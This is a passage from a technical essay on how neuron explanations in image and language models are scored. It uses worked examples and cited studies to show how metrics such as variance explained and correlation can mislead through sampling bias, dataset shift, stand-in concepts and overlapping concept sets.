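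Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. If a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs and someone adds 100 false labels to a correct concept, half of the concept's labels are wrong. Yet accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9% and AUC from 1 to 0.9995, because the concept is absent and the neuron inactive on nearly all inputs. The correlation falls much further, from 1 to 0.71. In the simulations, extra labels noticeably lowered every score except recall when concepts were present on more than a tenth of inputs.

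The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison on neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every neuron with every candidate concept and checked whether each score ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best of the scores they compared. They warn against relying too heavily on this result because final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

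Squared error is not among the 18 scores they tested, but we can work out how it would do. If both the neuron and the concept are always 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree. The raw reconstruction error is then one minus the accuracy, so it would fail for the same reason accuracy does. For the neuron with 100 active inputs, deleting half the labels raises the raw error from 0 to only 0.0005. Dividing by the variance fixes this. Variance explained after the best rescaling is the square of the correlation, so it should pass wherever correlation passes, except perhaps for explanations so weak that the square hardly changes.

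So variance explained behaves correctly on these tests, but it still gives "clock" 74%. The missing-labels test doesn't detect this problem because it deletes labels at random, so strong and weak activations lose labels equally often. If we delete a random half of the clock labels and a random half of the fish labels from the perfect explanation of the invented neuron, the variance explained drops from 100% to about 47%. Deleting every fish label and no clock labels removes 91% of the labels, but the variance explained only drops to 74%. Explanations written from a neuron's strongest inputs are likely to have this second kind of gap, because the person or model that writes them is shown clocks and no fish.

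To check whether random changes are realistic, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with those of a real broader category and got essentially the same results. They also argue that most real failures consist of a concept that is too broad or too narrow. They count polysemantic neurons under "too narrow", because an explanation that names one meaning, such as "clock", covers only part of the neuron's inputs. But the test only measures whether the score falls at all, so a fall of 0.002 counts as much as a fall of 0.5. This is one reason why passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

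Another reason is that both tests start with a correct concept and damage it, rather than starting with a plausible wrong one. In the example of the pets with collars, "pet" and "collar" have identical labels on all six pictures, so deleting half of the labels lowers both scores by the same amount, and we could not tell the two concepts apart from the result.

### The choice of inputs

Sampling can almost completely hide the neuron's response to fish. To imitate the mixed samples of the 2023 GPT-2 work, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the strongest activations and 25 random ones. For the invented neuron, all 25 of the strongest inputs show clocks, and the random ones contain on average half a clock, 5 fish and 19.5 other inputs. The variance of this sample is 5.83, nearly ten times that of the full dataset, because about half of the inputs have an activation of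 5. The error left by "clock" is 0.08, so "clock" explains 98.6% of the variance on the sample, compared with 74% on the full dataset.

This is why correlation, which passes both tests on all inputs, fails the extra-labels test on the mixed sample. The larger the share of strong inputs in a sample, the more closely any score on it resembles recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think the same bias explains why the 2023 audit found so many errors in GPT-2 explanations with such high scores.

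The known remedy for this bias is to weight each sampled input by the number of inputs it stands for. Oikarinen and colleagues mention that with a proper correction, researchers can oversample strong inputs and still pass the extra-labels test. The correction does not reduce noise, though. In about 60% of such samples, the 25 random inputs include no clocks. The corrected estimate would then treat clocks as 0.2% of the data instead of 2%, and the only way to fix this is to include more random inputs.

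Testing explanations on generated inputs favours concepts that are too narrow. Some methods have an image generator draw pictures of a concept and treat every picture in an ordinary dataset as lacking it. Some of those ordinary pictures do show the concept, so its labels are incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers who use these methods mostly choose scores that missing labels barely affect, which is sensible given their data but means that an explanation doesn't score lower for being too specific. Oikarinen's group suggests having a second model label both the generated and the ordinary pictures.

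Even with a large random sample and none of these problems, an FVU applies only to the dataset the sample came from. Suppose a second dataset has as many fish but a tenth as many clocks, so clocks make up 0.2% of it. The neuron still outputs 5 for a clock and 1 for a fish, but its variance is now about 0.206, of which "clock" explains 22% and "fish" 76%, so the ranking has reversed. "Clock" would explain all the variance on a dataset with no fish, as "fish" would on one with no clocks. Two teams using those two datasets could each correctly report an FVU of 0 for the same neuron with unrelated explanations.

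In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. A neuron could appear to encode a single simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex, and its apparent meaning could change from one dataset to the next. Weighted mixtures of neurons had the same problem. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the text, because common collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. A neuron might respond to many kinds of sentence, but a given collection might contain only one of them.

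Their advice was to test explanations on several datasets, and later work has partly followed it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are less likely to change meaning from one kind of text to another. The texts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection assembled from smaller ones. This makes a consistent pattern more convincing, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. It also does not examine weaker activations.

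Oikarinen and colleagues give a second explanation for the BERT result. They argue that Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the most strongly activating sentences, which amounts to measuring recall, and that recall is unreliable on any dataset. This is a fair point, and scoring on all inputs would probably have exposed part of the illusion. But it would not have exposed all of it, because if a dataset contains no fish, no score can show that the prediction "clock" is wrong for fish.

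Dalal and colleagues stress that, for the image neurons they studied, the margins measured on Google's pictures mostly held or improved on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. That was true for many labels, but some activation rates differed widely between these two ordinary datasets. Neuron 43 was active on 85.0% of Google's pictures without a central reservation, but on only 44.9% of such pictures in ADE20K. For "buffet", the share above 20% of the maximum rose from 12.4% on Google's pictures to 25.8% on ADE20K, so anyone relying on the Google figure would have been off by a factor of two.

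### Scoring weak and strong activations separately

The most direct way to find the fish is to stop averaging over the whole range. The "clock" explanation has a mean squared error of 0 on inputs where the neuron outputs 5, about 0.63 where it outputs 1, and 0.04 where it outputs 0. Some 80% of the total error sits in the middle group, and a glance at a few pictures from that group would reveal what they share. (The raw error is the right quantity for this purpose. FVU would divide by the variance within a group, which is close to 0 when all the activations in the group are alike.)

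*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applies this idea by extending the logical labels of Mu and Andreas, which describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. The method uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide the neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, it searches for the combination of three concepts whose labelled regions best overlap the parts of the pictures where the activation falls within that range.

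Some neurons respond to related concepts across their whole activation range. Neuron 455 in the last layer of ResNet-18 responds to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Other neurons respond to unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as neuron 368, whose labels include windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had reported 31% for the strongest activations alone.

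The two figures are not quite comparable. The newer study counts a neuron as polysemantic if any of its five labels is unrelated to the others, which gives each neuron more chances to qualify, and La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective. But even if the study overcounts considerably, many neurons would still seem to have a single meaning only because nobody examined their weaker activations.

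Weak activations do not always mean something, however. In the lowest range, the best labels were often lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to almost every picture. La Rosa and colleagues got such labels in all five ranges when they ran their method on untrained networks, so they treat these labels as the default for activations without a specific meaning. In ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest had such labels, but hardly any of the upper three did.

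These default labels also had the best scores. Average IoU fell steadily from 0.27 in the lowest range to 0.09 in the highest, because a label that covers most of every picture overlaps with almost anything. Averaged over the five ranges, IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's original method. Much of that apparent improvement comes from the ranges where the labels are least informative, so the average can't be interpreted without the scores for each range.

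More recent work on language models separates a neuron's responses by meaning instead of by strength. With the method Liu and colleagues published in 2026, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 groups of related meanings, and those in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. A single description would blur these groups together. However, the method starts from the texts that activate a neuron most, so it can separate several strong meanings but would miss a weak one like the fish.

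### How much does a match between a concept and a neuron establish?

The claim "this neuron is a clock neuron" can vary widely in strength, depending on what is meant by it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a useful scale. They developed it for the latents of sparse autoencoders, but it also applies to ordinary neurons. They treat a concept as the set of inputs that have it and a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it, and they distinguish three ways the two sets can match.

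- **Detection** requires the neuron to be active on every input that has the concept, apart from exceptions with zero probability. It may be active on any number of other inputs.
- **Separation** also requires it to be inactive on every input in the data that lacks the concept.
- **Approximation** extends the comparison beyond the data to the whole space of possible inputs, and allows a stated amount of error.

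The invented neuron detects clocks and fish equally well. It separates neither from the rest of the data, but it does separate "clock or fish". Neuron 43 comes close to detecting central reservations but is nowhere near separating them. For imperfect separation, Zhang and colleagues measure the share of inputs on which concept and neuron disagree. That share is 20% for "clock" and 2% for "fish", the reverse of the ranking by squared error, because it depends only on whether the neuron is active, not on how strongly. Neither measure can replace the other, since a disagreement of 2% would hide the clocks, which produce the neuron's strongest response, and explaining 74% of the variance hides the fish. For rare concepts, disagreement has the same weakness as accuracy, since a neuron that is never active disagrees with "clock" on only 2% of inputs.

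Reconstruction error on a probing dataset can at best support claims about separation on that dataset and about how strongly the neuron responds there. It gives no direct evidence of approximation, because the average leaves out the inputs that would test it. No finite dataset can establish approximation completely, and the amount of error also depends on how much weight one gives to inputs outside the dataset. In practice, the best available test is to try the explanation on inputs of a different kind.

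A held-out test set may be too similar to the original data to reveal a mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens sorted by first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that activated the latent roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" was also active on getBean and listBox. A rule describing that latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but over the whole vocabulary its F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.55. Zhang and colleagues think these latents stand for something like "the letter near the start", which is close to but different from the concept they were looking for.

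## Can the wrong concepts predict a neuron well?

The concept set for the invented clock-and-fish neuron contained both features that drove it, so the only risk was leaving one out of the explanation. But a concept set can contain none of the features the model uses, only stand-ins for them, and an explanation built from it may still have a low error.

### Skis standing in for snow

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on every picture with snow and 0 on every other picture, and snow appears in 10% of the probing dataset. The concept set lacks "snow" but includes "skis", which appear in 90% of the snow pictures and 1% of the others. The network doesn't use skis to compute the neuron's activation, so removing them from a picture would leave the activation unchanged.

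For a picture with skis, the best prediction from skis alone is the neuron's average activation on all pictures with skis, and likewise for pictures without. Out of 1,000 pictures, 99 show skis and 90 of those also show snow, so the prediction for a picture with skis is 90/99, or 0.909. Of the 901 pictures without skis, 10 show snow, so the prediction for those is 10/901, or 0.011. As a linear explanation, this is "0.898 × skis + 0.011".

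| Picture shows | Activation | Prediction | Share of probing dataset | Share of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow and skis | 1 | 0.909 | 9% | 2% |
| snow, no skis | 1 | 0.011 | 1% | 8% |
| skis, no snow | 0 | 0.909 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| neither | 0 | 0.011 | 89.1% | 85.5% |

On the probing dataset, the reconstruction error is

$$0.09 \times 0.091^2 + 0.01 \times 0.989^2 + 0.009 \times 0.909^2 + 0.891 \times 0.011^2 \approx 0.018.$$

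The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the FVU is 0.20 and skis explain 80% of the variance. The correlation is 0.89, above the 0.8 that OpenAI used in 2023 to identify well-explained neurons. Testing on held-out pictures from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because skis appear with snow just as often in those pictures.

The last column of the table describes new data in which snow is as common as before, but skis appear in only 20% of the snow pictures and 5% of the others. The neuron still detects snow perfectly. With the same weights, though, the error is now

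$$0.02 \times 0.091^2 + 0.08 \times 0.989^2 + 0.045 \times 0.909^2 + 0.855 \times 0.011^2 \approx 0.116,$$

which gives an FVU of about 1.29, worse than always predicting the mean. Even with the weights refitted to the new data, skis would explain only 3% of the variance.

With "snow" added to the concept set, the explanation becomes $w_s \times \text{snow} + w_k \times \text{skis} + d$, and exactly one choice of $w_s$, $w_k$ and $d$ fits the original data perfectly. Pictures with neither concept require $d = 0$, pictures with snow but no skis require $w_s = 1$, and pictures with skis but no snow require $w_k = 0$. The weight on skis therefore falls from 0.898 to zero, and the new explanation is also exact on the new data. Only 1.9% of the original pictures show one concept without the other. If there were no such pictures, the two concepts would have identical scores, and any weights that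 sum to 1 would fit perfectly with $d = 0$.

Several stand-ins can predict the neuron better than one. Suppose the set also contained "chairlift", "ski goggles" and similar concepts, each as common as skis in each group of pictures and independent of the others within each group. The best weighted sum of two such concepts would explain 89% of the variance, and the best sum of five would explain 95%. Five concepts that the network doesn't use could then make up an explanation with an FVU of 0.05.

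Having "snow" in the set also helps less if its scores are inaccurate. Suppose a second network supplies the scores, detects snow in 70% of the snow pictures and wrongly detects it in 2% of the others, with mistakes that are unrelated to skis. Least squares then gives skis a weight of 0.74 and snow 0.26. Together they explain 83% of the variance, so adding snow raises the correlation by slightly less than 0.02. With Oikarinen and Weng's threshold, the greedy search would choose skis first and then leave out snow.

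### Labels that failed on new pictures

In a real network it is hard to prove that a label is a stand-in, because nobody has a list of the features the network uses. But researchers can collect or generate new pictures that fit the label and check whether the neuron responds to them.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled 64 neurons of a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and snowy mountains. For each neuron, they searched for a label that separates pictures with at least 80% of its maximum activation from those with at most 20%. They scored labels by coverage, the share of these pictures that the label puts in the correct group. They then downloaded up to 100 pictures per label from Google. A label passed if at least 80% of the downloaded pictures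 they tested activated the neuron. Of the 64 labels, 32 passed.

The label "field" passed for both neuron 9 and neuron 50, with almost the same coverage (0.971 and 0.976). In a second test, on downloaded pictures that had been set aside, neuron 9's activation averaged 4.03 on pictures of fields and 1.97 on pictures for other labels. Neuron 50's activation averaged 1.15 and 1.11, so its label was almost useless for predicting its response to new pictures, even though its coverage was slightly higher. The differences for "cars" (neuron 28) and "plant" (neuron 40) were also not significant. The second test used at most 20 pictures per label, so it could have missed a weak preference. Coverage is also a cruder score than squared error because it ignores the middle of the activation range.

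Passing the tests doesn't prove that a label is correct either. Neuron 60 passed both tests with the label "broccoli, cheese", which is odd for a network that only has to recognise scenes. If the neuron responds to food in general, or to close-ups of small objects, Google's pictures of broccoli and cheese would activate it just as well.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generated the new pictures with a text-to-image model. For neuron 162 in ResNet-18, they derived the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" from pictures that strongly activated the neuron. Generated pictures of curly coats activated it 98% of the time, but pictures of small round beards did so only 26% of the time. Presumably, beards appeared in the original pictures because many dogs with curly coats also have them. In ResNet-50, pictures generated from the labels of six older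 methods activated the corresponding neurons 45% to 58% of the time on average, compared with 86% for the new method. Much of that lead is expected, because the new method discards labels that fail this same check.

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) suggests that ordinary collections of pictures contain enough stand-ins for a concept to produce good scores, although it predicts concepts from the activations of a ResNet-50 layer rather than activations from concepts. The researchers trained a detector for horses, for example, and collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses. Then they trained a second detector with those mistakes as its only examples of "horse". Over 148 concepts, the normal detectors reached an average accuracy of 81%, and the detectors trained on mistakes reached 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second group achieved about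 three quarters of the improvement over guessing without any correct examples of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations. Some of it may instead come from features that the pictures really share with the concept, since a cow mistaken for a horse also has legs and fur.

Networks also learn to rely on context, which makes stand-ins more likely. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a latent in a sparse autoencoder, trained on an object detector, that responds strongly to hands, and suggests that the detector may sometimes use a hand as a shortcut instead of robust features of the object. If a neuron detects a tool by the hand holding it, the obvious label, the tool's name, is the stand-in.

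Oikarinen and Weng show a ResNet-50 neuron for which something similar is possible. Their linear explanation from class labels combines crustaceans and wind instruments, while *Network Dissection* and MILAN labelled the neuron "hand" and "human hands". People hold both flutes and lobsters in photographs, and ImageNet has no class for hands. But LE(SigLIP), whose larger concept set included Broden's labels, also selected seafood, crustaceans and wind instruments. We can't tell from the correlations whether the neuron really responds to those things or SigLIP gives hands a low score when they fill only a small part of the picture.

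### Concept sets with the same span

New pictures can show, at least in principle, whether the neuron responds to snow or to skis. But some alternative explanations make the same prediction on every possible input, so measuring error can't distinguish between them.

Let $a$ be the list of a neuron's activations and $C$ the concept matrix, whose columns are the concepts. If the explanation includes a constant, one column consists of ones. The list of predictions is $Cw$, where $w$ holds the weights, and the reconstruction error is

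$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert a - Cw\rVert^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared differences divided by the number of inputs. The weights affect the error only through $Cw$. All the lists of predictions that some choice of weights can produce form the span of the concepts, and the lowest achievable error is determined by the point in the span that is closest to $a$. Two concept sets with the same span therefore have the same lowest error.

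To build such a second set, mix the concepts with an invertible matrix $A$, which means a mixing that can be undone. The new concept matrix is $C' = CA$. For any weights $w$ on the old concepts,

$$Cw = CA\,A^{-1}w = C'(A^{-1}w),$$

so the new concepts with weights $A^{-1}w$ give exactly the same predictions. In the other direction, $C'v = C(Av)$ for any weights $v$ on the new concepts. Each set can reproduce every prediction of the other, so neither can have a lower error.

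With two concepts $x$ and $y$, one such remix is $x+y$ and $x-y$. Any explanation in the first set translates into the second:

$$\alpha x + \beta y = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}(x+y) + \frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}(x-y).$$

A neuron that computes $3x + y$ is equally well described by $2(x+y) + 1(x-y)$. The two expressions are equal for every input, so the two explanations agree even on inputs very different from those in the probing dataset.

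Ordinary words can have the same relationship. Suppose the only pets in a dataset are dogs and cats, and no picture shows both. Then "pet" is the sum of "dog" and "cat", and the sets {dog, cat} and {dog, pet} have the same span. We could explain the same neuron as "2 × dog + 1 × cat" or as "1 × pet + 1 × dog". The first explanation suggests that the network detects the two animals separately, while the second suggests that it detects pets and adds something for dogs. Both have the same error on this dataset, although their errors could differ on a picture of a pet rabbit.

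The same thing happens in LE(Label) on ImageNet. Each picture has exactly one class label, so the label for a broader category is the sum of the labels of its classes. Adding the broader categories doesn't change the span, so it can shorten explanations but can't lower the best achievable error.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, because they also predict recorded responses from lists of features. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017, *Representational models*) point out that ordinary least squares compares only the subspaces that the feature sets span, so the best model can be rewritten with different features that have the same span. A penalty on the weights can separate models with the same span, because it acts as a prior assumption about which weights are likely. They therefore treat the penalty as part of the hypothesis. Even then, different pairings of features and assumptions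 can describe the same model.

### Does a shorter explanation settle the matter?

If two concept sets allow the same error, it seems natural to prefer the one that needs fewer concepts. A neuron that computes $x$ needs one concept from {x, y} but two from the remixed set, because $x = \frac{1}{2}(x+y) + \frac{1}{2}(x-y)$. For a neuron that computes $x+y$, the remixed set needs fewer concepts.

The penalty that Oikarinen and Weng use before their greedy search is only a rough substitute for counting concepts. It is mostly the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both descriptions of $x$. The small extra term on squared weights slightly favours the longer description, since ½² + ½² is less than 1². Rescaling the concepts would change the result without changing what the neuron does. The greedy search is closer to a true preference for short explanations because it stops when the gain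 is small.

There is a reasonable argument for taking short explanations seriously. If a network's features had nothing to do with human vocabulary, we would expect to need a long list of words to predict a neuron, and an accurate explanation with one or two concepts would be a surprising coincidence. The random-rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues gives this argument some support, because individual neurons matched human concepts more often than arbitrary mixtures of neurons did.

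But the argument only shows that something connects the word to the neuron, and a correlation in the data is enough for that. "Skis" is as short as "snow", so brevity doesn't help us choose between them. A short explanation can also be accurate when the network uses no single feature that matches the word. Suppose a network recognises snow from a large bright area, a soft texture and bluish shadows, combined in a way that people have no word for. "Snow" would summarise the result well and be much shorter than a description of the computation. Sparsity measures how economically our words describe the activations, not whether the network divides up its inputs the way our words do.

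In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical model to show that a preference for sparsity can favour stand-ins, by retaining a simple, stable cue and suppressing the more varied activity that makes up the behaviour itself. They then tested latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these latents. For the rest, a language model helped find text without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. Sparsity is probably not the only reason for the result, because they selected the latents by comparing two kinds of text, which may also favour cue words.

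### Missing and overlapping concepts

A missing feature also distorts the weights of concepts that do belong in the explanation. Suppose a neuron computes $a = \alpha x + \beta z$ and the concept set contains $x$ but not $z$. The best weight on $x$ alone is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a,x)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{\alpha\,\text{Var}(x) + \beta\,\text{Cov}(z,x)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{\text{Cov}(z,x)}{\text{Var}(x)} .$$

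The second term is the part of the missing feature $z$'s effect that $x$ picks up because $x$ and $z$ occur together. It is zero only if $x$ and $z$ are uncorrelated or if the neuron doesn't depend on $z$. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Leaving a concept out of the set can even reverse the sign of another concept's weight. Suppose a different neuron in the snow and ski example computes "2 × snow − 0.5 × skis", so skis lower its activation. If "snow" is missing from the set, the weight on skis becomes −0.5 + 2 × 0.898, or about 1.3. This explanation accounts for 67% of the variance, but anyone who relied on it would expect adding skis to a picture to raise the activation by about 1.3, when doing so would actually lower the activation by 0.5.

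Concepts that overlap cause a different problem. Let $x$ and $z$ be two concepts, both scaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of $\rho$. Start from the best weights and move an amount $\delta$ from $z$ to $x$. Each prediction changes by $\delta(x - z)$, apart from a constant that the fit can adjust. At the best fit, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with both concepts, so the reconstruction error rises by exactly

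$$\delta^2\,\text{Var}(x - z) = 2\delta^2(1-\rho).$$

If the neuron also has a variance of 1 and $\rho$ is 0.99, then replacing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with 1 and 0 raises the FVU by only 0.005, even though the first weights describe a neuron that responds equally to two concepts and the second describe a neuron that responds to only one. Which weights the regression produces may depend on a few unusual pictures, because the standard error of each weight is about seven times what it would be if the concepts were uncorrelated.

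A penalty makes the explanation look cleaner but doesn't solve this. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Zou and Hastie's result that the lasso, a penalty on absolute weights, picks arbitrarily from a group of correlated features. The paper deals with the opposite task, predicting a concept from activations, and notes that nobody had systematically examined what these arbitrary choices mean for recent work that locates neurons. Zou and Hastie's remedy was to add a penalty on squared weights, which tends to spread the weight across the group. Oikarinen and Weng's penalty includes this term but gives it only 1% of the emphasis. Once their greedy search has chosen one of two near-duplicates, it drops the other because adding it can't raise the correlation by 0.02.

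An older study shows how large a group of overlapping concepts can be. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) searched a hierarchy of about two million classes for descriptions of neurons in a scene classifier. Six of the classifier's ten categories were indoor scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. The 50 best descriptions of neuron 5 consisted of tables, floors, windows, ceilings, chairs, lamps, paintings and other things found in furnished rooms. The neuron may respond to one of these objects, several of them or rooms in general, though none of the 50 descriptions mentioned a room.

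A gap in the vocabulary can also make a neuron look polysemantic. Oikarinen and Weng use class labels to explain one ResNet-50 neuron mainly as coral reefs, coelenterates (a group that includes jellyfish and corals), digital clocks and fish, a mix of sea life and clocks with no obvious link. LE(SigLIP) explains the same neuron as "fluorescent", diving, aquarium, darkness and digital clock, which suggests that the neuron might respond to bright colours against a dark background. The class labels don't include this concept, so several classes may have stood in for it. Oikarinen and Weng did not test this reading, and the two explanations get their concept scores from different sources, so the vocabulary may not be the only reason they differ.

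### What a comparison of concept sets can show

Oikarinen and Weng ran LE(SigLIP) on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 with three different concept sets.

| Concept set | Number of concepts | Average correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, Broden labels and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 | 14.2% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 | 12.7% |
| ImageNet class labels | 1,000 | 0.338 | 11.4% |

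The largest set came second. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the common words are noisier and lack some of the precise class names useful for ImageNet pictures. The class labels did almost as well with a twentieth as many concepts, which fits that suggestion.

This ranking helps someone choose a vocabulary for predicting neurons on ImageNet with SigLIP. It measures the three spans only indirectly, because the search keeps at most ten concepts, may miss the best combination and depends on how well SigLIP recognises each concept. The top-ranked set also may not contain the features the model uses. For the snow neuron, a set with "skis" would beat a set with "mountain", although neither contains "snow". A set with "snow" could even lose to a set with the stand-in, because "snow" with the inaccurate scores described above would explain only 52% of the variance.

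*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the task of explaining a neuron as finding the concept in a given set that is most similar to it, as estimated on a probing dataset. Some concept will always be the most similar, even if the right one is missing. With some scores, leaving out the right concept also makes the wrong one look better. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) define a neuron's selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of the neuron's total association with all the concepts. They note that smaller concept sets tend to produce higher values. If a neuron's associations with snow, skis and dogs were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its selectivity for skis would be 0.33, and removing "snow" would raise it to 0.67.

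Neuroscientists compare sets of features in the same way, and *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* rightly takes a good score to suggest only that the information in the features correlates with the measured activity. Because feature sets often overlap, *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* recommends variance partitioning, in which researchers fit each set alone and then both together, and compare the results. With accurate scores, snow alone explains 100%, skis alone 80% and both together 100%. Snow therefore adds 20 points and skis add nothing, which correctly identifies skis as dispensable. With the inaccurate scores for snow, however, skis add about 32 points and snow only about 4. Variance partitioning can therefore expose a stand-in only if one of the sets contains a well-measured version of the right concept.

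Researchers can make the concept set larger. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use segmentation models that can mark the region of a picture that matches any given phrase, so their explanations don't depend on concepts that people have labelled in advance. But the user still has to choose which concepts to try. If nobody thinks of the right one, or if no phrase describes it, a wrong concept can still get the best score.

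### When a stand-in is good enough

For some purposes it may not matter that the explanation names the wrong concept. If someone only wants to forecast when the neuron will be active, and skis accompany snow wherever the network is used, "skis" will still explain 80% of the variance. A barometer is similarly useful for forecasting rain without causing it. *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging* makes a similar point about brain scans. Researchers can read the orientation of a visual pattern from the scans, but the signal may come from a coarse map of positions in the visual field instead of from finely tuned responses to orientation. In many cases this may not matter, because the experimenters only want to know what information the scans contain, in whatever form.

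The reply is sound only while the correlation stays the same. Anyone with access to the activations can keep checking the FVU on recent inputs and will notice when the stand-in stops working, but only after it has happened. They can't predict the failure from the original score.

A stand-in concept can mislead someone editing a model even if the data never change. Suppose an engineer wants a classifier to stop relying on the snow neuron's feature. Trusting the explanation that the neuron detects skis, she removes the skis from the training pictures and expects the neuron's activation on them to fall from 0.909 to 0.011. The actual activation stays at 1 because the snow is still there. This is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests separately whether a neuron is active on a concept and whether it plays a causal role in what the model does with that concept.

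A stand-in is also a poor guide to unusual inputs, which are often the reason for wanting an explanation. If one picture in every 1,000 shows skis in a shop window with no snow, those pictures raise the FVU by less than 0.01, but the prediction for each is almost completely wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a vision system will work in a snowed-in car park, or whether an attacker could trigger a neuron on purpose, is asking about pictures in which snow and skis don't appear together as usual.

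## What does the error that remains consist of?

Most explanations leave more error than "skis" did for the snow neuron. Even the best linear explanations for ResNet-50 leave up to about 86% of an average neuron's variance unexplained. A high error is as ambiguous as a low one, because several different failures can produce it.

### The neuron, the explanation or the simulator

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that their scores may be low because the neurons have no simple explanation, the explanations are poor, or the simulator is poor. They expect better explainers and simulators to raise the scores significantly, but they believe that the neurons themselves cause a large part of the difficulty.

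Their experiments give some support to each cause. When they fitted the explanations with the weaker CLIP network instead of SigLIP, the average correlation on ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.324, or from about 14% to 11% of the variance. The neurons and the simulator were the same, so the loss came from worse explanations. The search for concepts also missed some good ones. For LE(Label), keeping the four concepts with the largest weights gave a correlation of 0.296, slightly more than the 0.292 from the greedy search, which used 4.37 concepts on average.

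The simulator can cause a large error even if the explanation is perfect, as the inaccurate snow scores did in the ski example.

The best evidence that some neurons are harder to explain comes from a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In its last block, Oikarinen and Weng compared ordinary neurons with entries of the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. With the same explainer and simulator, the ordinary neurons scored 0.349 and the residual stream entries 0.146. Ordinary neurons pass one at a time through a step that treats positive and negative values differently, which favors using them individually. The residual stream has no such step, so its entries may be no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them. This comparison supports Oikarinen and Weng's view, although a neuron that seems to have no simple explanation may have one outside the concept set.

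Some of the low scores come from neurons that were never noticeably active on the probing dataset and so had almost no variance to explain. They make up about 5% of the ordinary neurons in that block, and leaving them out raises the average score from 0.349 to 0.363.

Oikarinen and Weng attribute the lower scores in ResNet-50's earlier layers partly to neurons that are harder to describe and partly to the loss of location when a channel is averaged over the picture. A hypothetical channel that outputs 1 wherever it detects grass and 0 elsewhere shows how much error averaging can cause. Its average is the share of the picture that grass covers. Suppose half the pictures have no grass, a quarter are one tenth grass and a quarter are nine tenths grass. The explanation "grass" is correct, but a simulator that only reports whether grass is present can do no better than predict 0.5 for every picture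 with grass. Each of those predictions is off by 0.4, so the reconstruction error is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. The variance is 0.1425, so the FVU is 0.56.

Concept scores for each position in the picture would remove that error. Oikarinen and Weng suggest taking them from Broden's pixel labels or from a segmentation model, though this would take much more computation.

### The right concepts in the wrong form

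An explanation can also name the right concepts but combine them wrongly. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are two independent properties, each present in half the inputs, and a neuron outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A neuron can do this by adding $x$ and $y$, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with 0.

The neuron is active on a quarter of the inputs, so its variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. Because the properties are independent, we can work out the best weight for each one separately:

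$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a,x)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{\tfrac14 - \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac14} = \frac12 .$$

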